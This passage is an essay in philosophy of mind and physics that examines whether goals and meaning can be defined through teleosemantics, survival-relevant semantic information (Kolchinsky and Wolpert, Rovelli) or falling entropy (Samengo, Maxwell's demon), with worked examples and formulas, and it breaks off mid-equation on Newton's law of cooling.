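In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that particles colliding by chance had formed an exact physical duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman would behave just as Davidson would have, but he has no ancestors and nobody designed him. On the selected-effect theory, his parts therefore have no functions, so on the standard teleosemantic theories he has no beliefs or desires. Davidson's own theory of content, which relied on history but not on natural selection, had the same consequence.

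Suppose an exact duplicate of Ava forms by chance while she is looking for her keys. The duplicate opens the same drawers Ava would have opened, and if the kitchen door is locked she goes round by the garden. Whatever is steering her is the same as in Ava, so if Ava's goal depends on what is steering her now, the duplicate has a goal too. Natural selection explains how Ava came to have a brain that can steer her this way, but the duplicate has the same kind of brain without that history.

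Consciousness makes the argument stronger. Many philosophers find it plausible that what someone experiences depends only on the present physical state of their body. If so, a duplicate of someone looking at a tomato experiences red, and it presumably seems to her that something red is there. If it does, she already has an intentional state. Dretske denied that experience depends only on what is inside the body. Neander and Papineau have argued instead that a creature could be conscious without having intentional states.

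Neander also tried to explain why people so naturally attribute functions to Swampman. In nature, nothing as intricate as an eye arises without selection or some other process of design, so whenever people see something like an eye, they assume it is for seeing. This assumption is reliable in real life but misleads them about an imaginary case in which the eye formed by chance.

In 1996 both she and Millikan compared the claim that intentional states depend on history with the claim that water is H₂O. In 1700 people could easily imagine water that was not H₂O, but no such water was possible. They argued that Swampman could likewise exist but could not have beliefs or desires. Biologists already recognise kinds that depend on history. For example, a chance duplicate of a foal would not be any mare's offspring.

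The comparison with water is inexact because being H₂O explains how water behaves today, whereas the duplicate behaves like Ava without sharing her history. A defender can reply that shared history explains why discoveries about one person's heart apply to other people's, while the duplicate's heart resembles theirs only by coincidence. The dispute is therefore about whether having a goal is more like having a certain structure or more like being somebody's daughter, which depends on history.

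In 2001 Papineau gave a different reply, which allows that Swampman might have beliefs and desires. He treats teleosemantics as a theoretical reduction, a claim about what intentional states are in the actual world. The actual world contains no Swampmen, so they are not counterexamples to teleosemantics, just as an imaginary liquid would not be a counterexample to a theory of water.

Peters (2014) argues in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* that teleosemantics cannot dismiss the objection as fiction, and offers a version that relies on actual organisms. A new mutation may also raise the objection without an imaginary duplicate. The first kimu with the state that red things cause would already have climbed the hill and avoided the snorf before natural selection had favoured that state. On Millikan's theory, the state would have had no content unless an older mechanism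 supplied it. Schulte also argues that admitting even the possibility of a Swampman with intentional states conflicts with the aim of reducing such states to selection. If something other than selection could give Ava's duplicate a goal, Ava has that other thing too, and we can ask why it is not enough to give Ava her goal.

Other philosophers define functions without appealing to history. On Bence Nanay's theory, a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to its owner's fitness, so the duplicate's heart has the function of pumping. But if a doctor could save the duplicate's life by listening to her heart, thumping would also contribute to her fitness, and Nanay would need a reason not to count it as a function. Gualtiero Piccinini defines functions as regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction. This may work for functions, but it would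 be circular as a definition of goals. Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert also avoid history, by defining meaningful information by its effect on whether a system keeps existing.

### Contents that no ancestor had

Real people have a milder version of Swampman's problem. None of Ava's ancestors saw a traffic light or a microwave oven, so natural selection cannot have favoured any response to them. Yet Ava can think about both and want either.

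Millikan's derived functions, such as that of the chameleon's new colour, provide one solution. A mechanism that natural selection favoured for recognising faces can acquire the purpose of recognising a particular face, such as that of Ava's new neighbour. On Millikan's account, the resulting concept is about the neighbour because the mechanism is working on her face as it worked on earlier ones. Each concept does not need its own history of selection because the mechanism that produces it has one.

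Learning may also be a kind of selection. In 2008 the philosopher Justine Kingsbury objected that selection requires reproduction, not just that some things survive and others are lost. If Ava considers two hypotheses and keeps one, the one she keeps has not reproduced.

Garson and Papineau reply in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* that a trait can get a function merely by persisting when others in the same population do not. They imagine a rat in a new place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One nerve cell in its brain responds to red things and another to blue things, and both connect to a third cell that makes the rat feed. Because the rat gets food only when it tries red things, its brain keeps the connection from the "red" cell and loses the one from the "blue" cell.

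The remaining connection has the function of making the rat feed, because that is why the brain kept it. When active, it represents something edible on the usual teleosemantic view, or something red on Neander's. Learning can therefore create new contents, but it doesn't settle the disagreement about the frog.

If persistence were enough for something to have a function, too many things would have one. Hard pebbles last longer than soft ones on a beach, but their hardness is not for anything. The rat's two connections differ because they belong to one population and a useful effect of one leads to the loss of the other. The requirement of a population is the main reason the pebbles and the leak that gassed the scientist do not count as having functions, so the definition of a population must not assume that its members are there for a purpose.

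The rat has also learned only a new sign of an old goal, since it was already disposed to seek food. Garson and Papineau concentrate on perception and only sketch how to extend the account to concepts. For learning to create new goals, the reward itself has to help determine what they are, as in Papineau's account of learned desires.

If learning does create functions, Ava's duplicate will begin to acquire them as soon as her brain starts keeping some connections and losing others. This makes the theory's conclusion about her less severe but stranger, because she will go from having no goals to having some, possibly without anyone, including her, noticing a change.

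A simple appeal to selection also cannot explain how physicists can think about quarks. Quarks are everywhere, so an animal could not have gained an advantage over its rivals by detecting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no other naturalistic theory yet explains such thoughts clearly either.

### Directed, but neither true nor false?

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that natural selection can produce states that are directed at things and can fail, but they deny that this gives the states content. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, explain the objection using automatic car headlights. A sensor tracks the light outside, and if it fails, the headlights may stay off at night. Hutto and Myin accept that animals have evolved similar tracking states, but they argue that a state can guide an animal's response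 to something without representing that anything is the case, so it need not be true or false.

Hutto and Myin also argue that a thought represents its object in a particular way, for instance as Hesperus rather than as Phosphorus, and that natural selection cannot settle which. Sober's reply to Fodor does not help here, because it shows only that selection can distinguish between two properties that occur together, and Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet with the same properties. Hutto and Myin conclude that basic minds have no content, and that content depends on social practices.

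Mann and Pain agree that adding a function to a correlation does not produce truth or falsity, and they think Dretske's and Neander's theories may be open to this objection. On Millikan's theory, though, a signal's content is what it must correspond to for its consumer to work normally, so a bee's dance is false if there is no nectar where it indicates.

Hutto and Myin could say that the dance has merely failed, as the headlights might, but a belief can be false without leading to failure. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that sets off towards a stream, believing there is water there. The stream has dried up, but the monkey finds a pool on the way and drinks. Its behaviour succeeds although its belief was false. Papineau can explain this because the belief's specific function was to match the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream, and there was none.

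On the example of Venus, Mann and Pain reply that a theory of content need not meet Hutto and Myin's demand. They say Millikan can explain how someone fails to realise that Hesperus is Phosphorus without supposing that the person's thoughts represent the planet in two different ways.

How a state represents its object is the more serious issue for a definition of goals. Hutto and Myin do not deny that selection can direct a frog at its prey, so the frog might have a goal even if its signals were never true or false. But Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother, although Jocasta was his mother. If the function of his desire is to bring about marriage to a certain woman, however anyone describes her, the function alone cannot explain why he wanted to marry her under one description and not the other.

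## Can meaning be defined as information that helps a system survive?

Ava's chance duplicate has no history of natural selection, but she needs food as much as Ava does. If something in her brain matches where the food is, the match helps keep her alive, however it came about. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) base a theory of meaning on such matches in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They define semantic information, which means something to the system that has it, as the information about its environment that a system needs to keep existing. The definition refers only to how a system and its environment behave from now on, so it applies to organisms, newly made synthetic cells and even rocks.

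### What happens when the information is scrambled

The theory divides the world into a system, X, and its environment, Y. At time 0, a joint distribution p(x₀, y₀) gives the probability of each combination of their states. The two then affect each other until a later time τ. A viability function, V, measures how far the system still exists at that time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy:

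V = −H(X_τ) = Σ p(x_τ) log₂ p(x_τ)

They choose entropy because a system has far fewer ways of being alive than of being dead. They cite an estimate that the atoms of an *E. coli* cell have about 2^46,000,000 times as many possible arrangements as living ones. If probability spreads widely over all the arrangements, very little of it can fall on the living ones. Roughly,

P(viable) ≤ (log₂ N − H) / (log₂ N − log₂ A)

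where N is the number of possible states and A the much smaller number of viable ones. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, 2¹⁰ viable ones and an entropy of 82 bits, the chance of being viable is at most about 20%.

Low entropy is therefore necessary for survival but not sufficient, because the probability may be concentrated on nonviable states. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so their measure might not detect a change from one to the other. They considered using the probability of being in a viable state instead, but nobody can list the viable states of even one bacterium.

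To find out whether the system's information matters, they compare what happens with what would have happened without it. A full scrambling replaces the initial distribution with one in which the system and environment are independent:

p(x₀, y₀) → p(x₀) p(y₀)

The same systems and environments are still there, but now they are paired at random. The viability value of the information is the viability that the system loses as a result:

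ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled) = H(X_τ, scrambled) − H(X_τ, actual)

Kolchinsky and Wolpert give three examples. If we swap rocks between fields, about as many will crumble to dust within a year as if we had left them in place. Hurricanes need a constant flow of energy from warm sea to cool air, but if we move them to other places with both, they will be in much the same state an hour later. Birds that hide food remember particular hiding places, so if we put them in random parts of the forest, they cannot find their stores, and more of them die within a year. The viability value of information is therefore low for rocks and hurricanes and high for these birds.

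### How much of the information is semantic?

Scrambling all of a system's information shows whether the information is useful, but not which part of it is. Suppose food is in one of two places, and the system has one bit of information about where. It also has 1,000 bits about other things that make no difference to its survival. Scrambling all 1,001 bits would harm the system, although only one of them matters.

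Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also consider partial scramblings. A function φ gives each state of the environment a label, and states with the same label become indistinguishable to the system:

p̂(x₀ | y₀) = p(x₀ | φ(y₀))

If every state has its own label, nothing changes. If all the states share one label, the scrambling is complete. The optimal intervention is the one that removes as much information as possible without changing the system's viability. The amount of semantic information is what remains:

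I_sem = min I(X₀; φ(Y₀)), over every φ that leaves V unchanged

Dividing this by the original mutual information gives the semantic efficiency, the fraction of the information that matters.

The semantic content of a system's state x₀ is the distribution p̂(y₀ | x₀) under the optimal intervention. This distribution gives the probability of each state of the environment when the system is in x₀, once the intervention has removed all information irrelevant to the system's survival. For a bird in a certain brain state, the content would include the probabilities of different hiding places.

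Kolchinsky and Wolpert apply these definitions to a simulated agent in a row of five locations. The agent starts in the middle, at location 3, and the food is equally likely to be at any of the five. The agent moves towards an internal target, which matches the food's location exactly. It eats when it comes within one location of the food, and it dies if it goes five steps without eating.

The mutual information between the target and the food is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But from location 3 the agent can already reach food at 2, 3 or 4, so it doesn't need to distinguish between these. The optimal intervention merges them and keeps 1 and 5 separate, which leaves three possibilities with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. Their entropy is

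(1/5) log₂ 5 + (3/5) log₂ (5/3) + (1/5) log₂ 5 ≈ 1.37 bits

So 1.37 of the 2.32 bits are semantic, an efficiency of about 0.6. The merging also changes the content of the agent's states. A target of 2 originally indicated that the food was at location 2, but its semantic content is that the food is at 2, 3 or 4, each with probability one-third.

The viability value of the agent's information is about 22.1 bits. Full scrambling makes the target and the food independent, and in 6 of their 25 possible combinations the agent never gets close enough to the food. Kolchinsky and Wolpert gave the dead state an entropy of 100 bits, so a roughly one-in-four chance of death lowers viability by more than 20 bits. A higher entropy for the dead state would have increased the viability value, but the amount of semantic information would still have been 1.37 bits.

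Dividing 22.1 by 2.32 gives a benefit of about 9.5 bits of viability per bit of information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare this with the work needed to acquire the information, which is at least k_B T ln 2 per bit. The same work could instead have lowered the agent's entropy by one bit, so the information adds about 9.5 times as much viability as that minimum work could have added directly. The ratio can be far higher. If a hamburger containing a million joules of free energy is in one of two places, and the agent has time to reach only one, knowing which gains it half a million joules on average. The minimum work needed to acquire that bit is still only k_B T ln 2.

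The agent has all its information at the start, whereas a bacterium has to keep collecting it. For systems like the bacterium, Kolchinsky and Wolpert keep the initial distribution unchanged and scramble how the system responds to its environment at each step. They measure the information with transfer entropy, which Mattingly and colleagues also used for *E. coli*.

### A forager with a noisy sensor

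*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to a more realistic model. A forager moves across a square at a constant speed, burning fuel as it goes, and dies when its tank is empty. It collects any food within one unit and detects food up to four units away. When it detects food, it turns and travels straight towards it until it has collected an item. Each item supplies a tenth of a tank.

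They scrambled the forager's information by adding noise to its sensor. At noise level η, the direction it takes is off by a random angle of up to η × 180 degrees either way, so each detection gives it log₂(1/η) bits. They ran the model 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels and used the forager's expected lifetime rather than its negative entropy as the viability function.

A little noise made almost no difference, but beyond a certain level the forager's lifetime fell sharply. The geometry of the model explains where this happens. When food is four units away and the forager can reach one unit to either side, it will miss the food if its direction is off by more than about 14.5 degrees, the angle whose sine is 1/4. The critical noise level is therefore

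η_c = (1/π) sin⁻¹(1/4) ≈ 0.080

which corresponds to about 3.64 bits per detection. Sowinski and colleagues call this the semantic threshold. It stayed the same when they changed the forager's speed or the way it searched for food. A forager with a completely random sensor still found some food by accident. At one of the speeds they tested, their formula gives it a lifetime of 0.83 of a full tank, compared with the half tank it started with.

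The threshold differs from the amount of semantic information as Kolchinsky and Wolpert define it. Even a small error makes the forager travel slightly further to its food, which slightly shortens its expected life. Losing any information therefore reduces viability, so strictly speaking all of it is semantic, and a perfect sensor provides an infinite amount. To get a useful figure, someone has to decide how large a loss can be ignored.

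The model is good evidence that researchers can calculate these quantities and that the threshold does not depend on small details, since percentiles of the forager's lifetime gave the same threshold as the average. But the model does not explain why staying alive is the forager's goal. Sowinski and colleagues decided that an empty tank would count as death, and they programmed the forager to head for food.

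### Rovelli's version

The physicist Carlo Rovelli had built on an earlier presentation of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's model. Rovelli (2016), in *Meaning = Information + Evolution*, begins with physical correlation, which he defines by counting possibilities. If system A has N_A possible states, B has N_B, and the pair has N_AB, then the information they have about each other is

log₂(N_A × N_B) − log₂ N_AB

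Each end of a compass needle can be a north or a south pole, which would allow four combinations, but the ends must be opposite, so only two are possible. Each end therefore has one bit of information about the other, whether or not anybody looks at the needle.

Such correlations are everywhere, so Rovelli adds survival to pick out the meaningful ones. He represents death as a threshold: an organism is alive as long as its entropy is below a certain value. Let d(x, y) be the probability that the organism has crossed the threshold by time t, if its internal variable starts at x and the environment at y. Then

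P = Σ p(x, y) d(x, y)

P̃ = Σ p(x) p(y) d(x, y)

M = P̃ − P

P is the probability of dying with the correlation in place, and P̃ is the probability of dying without it. Rovelli calls M the significance of the information, and the information is directly meaningful if P and P̃ differ.

For example, suppose that food is equally likely to be to the left or right of a bacterium. The bacterium starves with probability 0.1 if it swims towards the food and 0.7 if it swims away. If it always swims towards the food, P is 0.1. If its direction is independent of the food, it goes the wrong way half the time, so P̃ is 0.4 and M is 0.3.

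When food is abundant, the bacterium will not starve whichever way it swims, so M is zero. Rovelli still wants to call its information meaningful, because the same correlation could keep it alive when food is scarce. He therefore counts information as indirectly meaningful if erasing it would reduce the chance of acquiring information that can be meaningful, possibly in a different context. He hopes this will extend the definition, step by step, to things like reading a newspaper, which probably does not affect whether the reader survives the day. But almost any correlation could matter to survival in some context, so this extension excludes very little.

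Evolution does not appear in Rovelli's formulas, despite his paper's title. Evolution explains why so many organisms have useful correlations, but M would be just as high for Ava's chance duplicate as for Ava. Kolchinsky and Wolpert deliberately leave evolution out. *The Natural Philosophy of Economic Information* notes this and then tries to fit their measure into an evolutionary framework.

### Food, sugar and mistakes

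The two theories use no mental terms, and they give a new answer about the bacterium that climbs a gradient of useless sugar. Suppose the sugar can be nutritious or useless, and on the left or the right, with all four combinations equally likely. The bacterium always swims towards the sugar, so it has one bit of information about which side the sugar is on.

When the sugar is useless, its direction doesn't affect the bacterium's survival. The optimal intervention therefore merges the two useless cases and keeps the two nutritious ones separate, which leaves half a bit of information. The state that sends the bacterium left then raises the probability of nutritious sugar on the left from 25% to 50%, but useless sugar is equally likely to be on either side. The state thus carries semantic information about where the food is, but not about where the useless sugar is. By contrast, Neander's theory,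 extended to bacteria, implied that the signal is about the concentration.

This works only because useless sugar is one of the possibilities. If all the sugar in the bacterium's world were nutritious, no state of the environment would have sugar on one side and food on the other, so no function φ could separate the two properties. Experimenters could separate them by adding useless sugar, in line with Sober's reply to Fodor, but this would change the initial distribution and therefore the content of the bacterium's states.

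The content can also be unsettled because more than one intervention can be optimal. Suppose an animal has information about two stores of food, either of which would keep it alive, and has time to reach only one. We can scramble its information about either store without harming the animal, but not about both. Two interventions are therefore optimal, and the animal's brain state has a different content under each. Kolchinsky and Wolpert interpret this as the animal having redundant sources of semantic information.

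Mistakes are harder to account for. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that a system misrepresents the world when its information has a negative viability value. When they made their simulated agent move away from its target, the value of its information fell to about −13.7 bits, or −5.9 per bit. But this agent's target matches the food's location exactly. If an animal knew where its food was and ran away from it, the fault would be in its behaviour rather than its beliefs.

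Viability value also can't identify one false signal among many true ones, because it is an average over a distribution. Ava may be wrong about where her lunch is today even though her beliefs about food usually help her survive. The semantic content of a single state is a probability distribution, so it doesn't determine whether the state is false either. The bacterium's leftward state gives a 50% probability to there being no food at all, so finding none doesn't make it false. This resembles the disjunction problem in Dretske's theory.

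Another of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measures might help. They define the pointwise semantic information for a state x₀ and an environment y₀ as

log₂ [ p̂(x₀, y₀) / (p̂(x₀) p̂(y₀)) ]

This score is negative when the two occur together less often than they would by chance. If all of the information from the simplified sensor, which is right nine times out of ten, matters for survival, a correct reading scores 0.85 bits and an incorrect one scores −2.3, with an average of 0.53, as before. A negative score could therefore identify a single error. In the example with two kinds of sugar, a bacterium that swam towards useless sugar would score zero, so it would be neither right nor wrong. However, Kolchinsky and Wolpert do not present the measure as a test for error, and an improbable combination is not quite the same as a false signal.

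Rovelli does allow a single state to be false. If one value of the bacterium's internal variable makes it swim right, that value means the food is on the right, and is false if the food is on the left. This result is correct, but it doesn't follow from the formula for M, which also averages over all the cases. Rovelli works out what the state means from which action would succeed, as success semantics does. He accepts that this is a very indirect notion of truth, based on how effective it is to hold something true.

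### Goals that do not help survival

Neither theory explains why an animal has one goal rather than another at a particular moment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat self-maintenance as an intrinsic goal of organisms and other systems that actively maintain themselves, and they use it to explain what the states of such systems mean. A hunting lion and a hiding lion therefore have the same goal as each other and as the bacterium.

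Some goals also work against survival. A torpedo that homes in on a ship destroys itself, and better information about the ship makes it do so sooner. Scrambling that information would help the torpedo last longer, so the information has negative viability value. On this theory, a torpedo that hits its target has misrepresented the world. Pacific salmon that find their home stream usually die soon after spawning, so the theory has the same problem with the information that guides them there.

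The definition would work better for the salmon if we measured the survival of their lineage instead of each fish. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) discuss a related measure in *The Physics of Life*, the fitness value of information, which is how much a signal can increase a population's growth rate. But switching to lineages changes both the system and what counts as success for it, and it doesn't help with the torpedo or with people who risk their lives for a cause or want to be buried at sea.

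Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, drops the link between meaning and survival. His example is the teachings of the Buddha, which changed the world but probably had little effect on how long the Buddha lived or how many descendants he had. Bartlett compares the possible futures of a whole system when certain information is intact and when it is scrambled, then divides the difference between the two distributions by the number of bits scrambled.

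This measure applies to the Buddha's teachings, but it is further from a definition of goals. It shows how much difference some information makes, but not whether that difference is good or bad for anything. It is never negative, so it can't identify mistakes. By this measure, a scratch on the marble that changes where it comes to rest would also have meaning.

### What does the theory exclude?

The original theory excludes rocks and hurricanes, but this result depends on the distribution we start with. Imagine a collection of salt crystals and quartz pebbles, with all the salt in deserts and all the quartz in rivers, because any salt in the rivers dissolved long ago. If we scramble the pairing, half the salt ends up in rivers and dissolves. The match between the minerals and their surroundings helped preserve them, so by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition the crystals have semantic information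 about how wet their surroundings are.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert could reply that the crystals, unlike swimming bacteria, acquire no new information. They could also say that being an agent is a matter of degree, since they suggest that a system is an agent to the extent that it has a lot of semantic information. Hurricanes raise a similar problem. They had no useful information because we moved them only to other places with warm seas. If some of those places had been over land, the scrambling would have destroyed some hurricanes.

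Later applications cover a wide range of systems. *The Physics of Life* reports semantic thresholds in networks of coupled oscillators and in a model planet whose living things help regulate its climate. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) examines the planetary case. Bartlett and colleagues still think that using semantic information is distinctive of living and nearly living systems, and that a hurricane may have none.

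Krzanowski (2020), in *Does purely physical information have meaning?*, objects that meaning comes from agents capable of cognition, and that attributing it to plants and single cells such as bacteria trivialises it. He also argues that Rovelli's use of Shannon's mathematics brings in a model of communication in which agents exchange messages.

The second objection is weak, because counting the possible states of a compass needle does not require a sender or a receiver. The first is partly a disagreement about words. Rovelli claims only that a bacterium's information is the first link in a chain that leads to human thought, not that the two are alike. If meaning requires cognition, a non-circular theory still needs an account of cognition, and Krzanowski accepts that nobody knows precisely how cognitive agents create meaning.

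### Who chooses what counts as survival?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert criticise earlier theories for relying on a goal that a scientist assigns to the system. Yet they concede that their own viability function is "exogenously determined by the scientist". They defend it by arguing that a viability function must apply to any physical system, whereas a utility function usually applies only to a particular situation. They also argue that a system nearly always has to exist to achieve anything else, and that scientists may one day be able to derive the function from the system's dynamics.

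Two later papers, both co-authored by Kolchinsky, make a stronger claim. Sowinski and colleagues call viability "endogenously defined", and Bartlett and colleagues say that it emerges from the dynamics of the system and its environment. This is true once someone has chosen what to measure. The dynamics then determine how long a forager lives or how much its entropy rises, but not whether to measure lifetime, entropy or the number of offspring. Sowinski and colleagues themselves note that a system's existence can be defined in different ways.

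The formulas don't require V to measure survival. V could instead increase as a salt crystal dissolves, and any information that sped this up would then count as meaningful. The theory therefore needs a reason to prefer survival. One proposal is that systems that maintain themselves set their own standards of success.

The scientist also chooses the boundary of the system, the timescale and the initial distribution. A bird's memory of its stores has a high value over a year but almost none over a second. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that we could make these choices objectively by picking whichever maximise semantic information. For the initial distribution, this means choosing

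p* = argmax ΔV(q), over all initial distributions q

This is the distribution under which the system benefits most from its information. In the same way, a search over boundaries and timescales might find the agents in a physical system without anyone pointing them out.

This would make the choices less arbitrary, but the resulting distribution may not match the environment in which the system actually lives. For the agent in the row of five locations, with its starting point fixed, information is most valuable if the food is always at one end or the other, with equal probability. A scrambled agent would then starve in half of the cases instead of about a quarter. If the food is usually in the middle, the contents we derive from this distribution may belong to a different environment from the agent's own. The method could also count the salt and quartz as a case of useful information. We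 would still have to decide whether to maximise the value of the information, its amount or its benefit per bit, a question that Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave for future work.

Krzanowski raises a deeper worry about whether the probabilities belong to information at all or only reflect what we don't know. A single bird is in one forest with one set of stores, so its memory correlates with the stores only relative to a range of other birds, forests or moments. Rovelli similarly notes that his own definition depends on how things could have been. He replies that physics is full of such possibilities, and that physicists can construct them from the many instances of the same thing that nature supplies, such as falling stones. But he raises "a small red flag", because we do not know how far we impose this structure of possibilities on the world ourselves.

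In his later *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), Rovelli argues that knowledge is a physical correlation and that all knowledge is from some perspective. On that view, it may be a mistake to require a definition to be observer-independent.

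## Is a goal a state towards which a system's entropy falls?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert had to decide what counts as survival before they could say which information was meaningful. In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) proposes a criterion that needs no such decision, because it compares only how widely probability is spread over a system's states at the start and at the end.

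### Many starts, one end

Samengo starts from the flexibility that Nagel called plasticity. A dog hides its bone whatever is going on around it, and a self-driving car reaches the car park from anywhere in the city and in any traffic. Many initial states lead to one final state or a few similar ones, so the entropy falls.

Suppose a robot puts a ball in a basket, and the ball is equally likely to start at any of 1,024 places in the room. The entropy of the ball's position is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. When the robot has finished, the ball is certainly in the basket, so the entropy has fallen by 10 bits to zero. If the robot instead used four baskets equally often, 2 bits would remain, and the entropy would fall by only 8. Samengo allows some freedom in the final state, and even occasional failures, such as an own goal in football.

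However, the basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different states of an isolated system never evolve into the same state. The ball can go from 1,024 places to one only if something else, such as a record in the robot's memory, now depends on where the ball started. By Landauer's principle, erasing that 10-bit record releases at least 10 k_B T ln 2 of heat, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at 300 kelvin. (Samengo gives the heat as k_B T per bit, without the factor ln 2.) *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) says that modern computers use about a billion times this minimum.

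The robot can also avoid releasing this heat for as long as it keeps the record. Daniel C's *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* lists three ways to lower a subsystem's entropy without breaking the second law: releasing waste heat, filling a memory, and using information that a memory already holds. Suppose the robot knew from the start where the ball was. The ball and the record matched, so together they had only 10 bits of entropy. Moving the ball to the basket leaves 10 bits in the record and none in the ball, so the total stays the same.

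Samengo also argues that, conversely, if a system's entropy falls, an observer can ascribe a goal to it. The goal is the small set of states in which the system ends up. The observer must first check that the entropy does fall. A car that makes a trip once may not be self-driving, so the observer must see it reach the same place from other starting points and in other traffic. Provided this check is made, Samengo treats goal-directed behaviour and falling entropy as equivalent.

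People can have goals that raise a system's entropy. Ava shuffles a new pack of cards because she wants them in no particular order. The entropy of their order rises from zero to log₂ 52!, or about 226 bits, yet she has achieved her goal. A defender of the definition could instead consider the entropy of how well mixed the pack is, which falls because shuffling leaves any pack well mixed, however it started. But by the same reasoning, a gas that spreads through a room would have the goal of being evenly spread.

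The criterion does badly on the failure test too, because it identifies the goal with the states that the system usually reaches. As with attractors, the broken thermostat that heats the room to 30 °C would be reaching its goal. Ponce de Leon's voyages never converged on the fountain of youth, so finding it would not have been his goal. The criterion also doesn't determine which goal a system has. If the robot's battery always ends up nearly flat, the entropy of its charge has fallen too, so running down the battery is as good a candidate for the robot's goal as putting the ball in the basket.

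### The gas and the demon

Samengo's main example comes from a thought experiment that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell proposed in 1867. Kastner (2025), in *Maxwell's Demon*, quotes the letter in which Maxwell describes a being who watches the molecules of a gas and opens a hole between two vessels to let fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. The being makes the hot gas hotter and the cold gas colder without doing any work, which the second law of thermodynamics seems to forbid.

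In Samengo's version, the demon lets molecules pass from the right chamber to the left but not back, so they all end up on the left. Each molecule could have started in either chamber, so the gas loses one bit of entropy per molecule, or about 2.4 × 10²² bits for a litre of air at room temperature. By the entropy criterion, the gas has the goal of shrinking, and Samengo calls this "a rather accurate description" of how it behaves.

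The demon's memory meanwhile fills with a record of where the molecules came from. Chattopadhyay and colleagues recount that the physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1982 that a demon could in principle gain and store information without raising the entropy of its surroundings, and that only erasing the information must raise it. For the litre of air, erasing one bit per molecule would release at least 70 joules of heat, which is also the least work a piston would need to halve the gas's volume at constant temperature. *Second Thoughts on the Second Law* (2018) states the converse of Landauer's principle: if N blank memory cells become random, their owner can extract N k_B T ln 2 of work from the heat of the surroundings.

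Entropy falls if we draw the system's boundary around the gas alone, but it stays constant if we include the demon and its memory, because the memory preserves the details of the initial state. Under this definition, shrinking therefore counts as the gas's goal only if the observer leaves the demon out of the system.

Samengo thinks the same is true of living things. Animal cells take in glucose, a large, orderly molecule, and give off heat and smaller molecules that can be arranged in many more ways. A plant seems to grow because we define it as what comes up every spring, not as the dead matter it leaves on the ground every autumn. An observer who specified the state of every particle in the universe would find no goals, because on that description the entropy would be zero and, since the laws are reversible, would stay zero.

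Kastner disputes part of this physics, arguing that quantum uncertainty defeats the demon when it measures the molecules rather than when it erases its memory. If so, entropy rises earlier in the process, but it must still rise somewhere outside the gas, so the boundary matters just as much. Kastner's account of probability is a greater challenge to Samengo. In classical physics, Kastner says, what counts as disordered depends on the observer, but if quantum processes are truly random, the growth of entropy is an objective fact. In that case, even an observer who knew everything could not keep the universe's entropy at zero.

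Daniel C makes entropy objective in another way, by defining a state's entropy as the length of the shortest computer program that can print a description of it. A gas with all its molecules in one corner has a short description, whatever anyone knows or believes about it, though the choice of computer makes a small difference to the length. However, this definition doesn't tell us where to draw the system's boundary. As the demon works, the shortest description of the gas gets shorter, but that of the demon's memory gets longer.

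### Do observers create goals?

Samengo concludes that "purposeful agents do not exist per se". Observers create them by choosing which parts of the world belong to the system. The choice is not arbitrary, because brains evolved to make useful predictions with little effort. Nobody can track everything that happens in a dog's brain, but anyone can predict much of what the dog will do by assuming that it wants to bury its bone. If the demon worked only some of the time, "the gas wants to shrink" would predict less well, and an observer might look for a better model.

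Leaving out the observer could make the definition of a goal non-circular, but it would also make it too broad. We could say that a system has a goal if its entropy decreases within some boundary. This uses no purposive terms, and whether entropy decreases within a given boundary can be a matter of fact, just as a passenger's speed is a fact once we have said whether it is relative to the train or the ground. But entropy decreases within far too many of the possible boundaries for this definition to pick out the systems that have goals.

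If we also require that an observer find it useful to ascribe a goal to the system, fewer systems qualify. But a thing is useful only for some end. Samengo accepts that observing goal-directed behaviour is itself goal-directed behaviour, so the observer's goal needs an explanation too. If that goal requires another observer, there is a regress. If the observer can ascribe the goal to itself, the goal depends on an act that was already goal-directed.

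Samengo suggests that a brain ascribes purposes to itself in much the same way as to other things, but admits to having no finished account of the self. A program could replace the observer by searching every set of variables for those whose entropy falls. With 20 variables there are about a million sets, and the program could check them all without having goals of its own. But it would still need a rule for discarding the uninteresting sets, and in Samengo's account that rule comes from the observer's needs. The entropy criterion is therefore still circular, because it relies on an observer that already has goals.

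Boundaries matter just as much for agents that try to increase entropy. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) discusses simulated agents that maximise the entropy of their own future. They avoid dying only because the simulation assigns zero future entropy to a dead agent. In a more realistic model, a dead agent would dissolve into its surroundings, which would raise the entropy. An entropy-maximising agent should then seek death, unless its designers have already drawn a boundary between it and its environment.

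### Freezing water and a cooling cup

Falling entropy is not enough for a system to have a goal. If Ava puts trays of water at various temperatures into a freezer at −18 °C, they all end up as ice at −18 °C. Each gram of water loses about 1.2 joules per kelvin of entropy as it freezes, while the freezer gains about 1.3. If it were enough for entropy to fall towards the same end state from many starting states, the water would have the goal of becoming ice.

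Hot drinks also converge. In an experiment described by JoVE, which publishes videos of laboratory methods, 680 millilitres of water cooled from 100 °C to 50.6 °C in 35 minutes. Newton's law of cooling gives the temperature after t minutes as

T(t) = T_s + (T₀ − T_s) e^(−kt)

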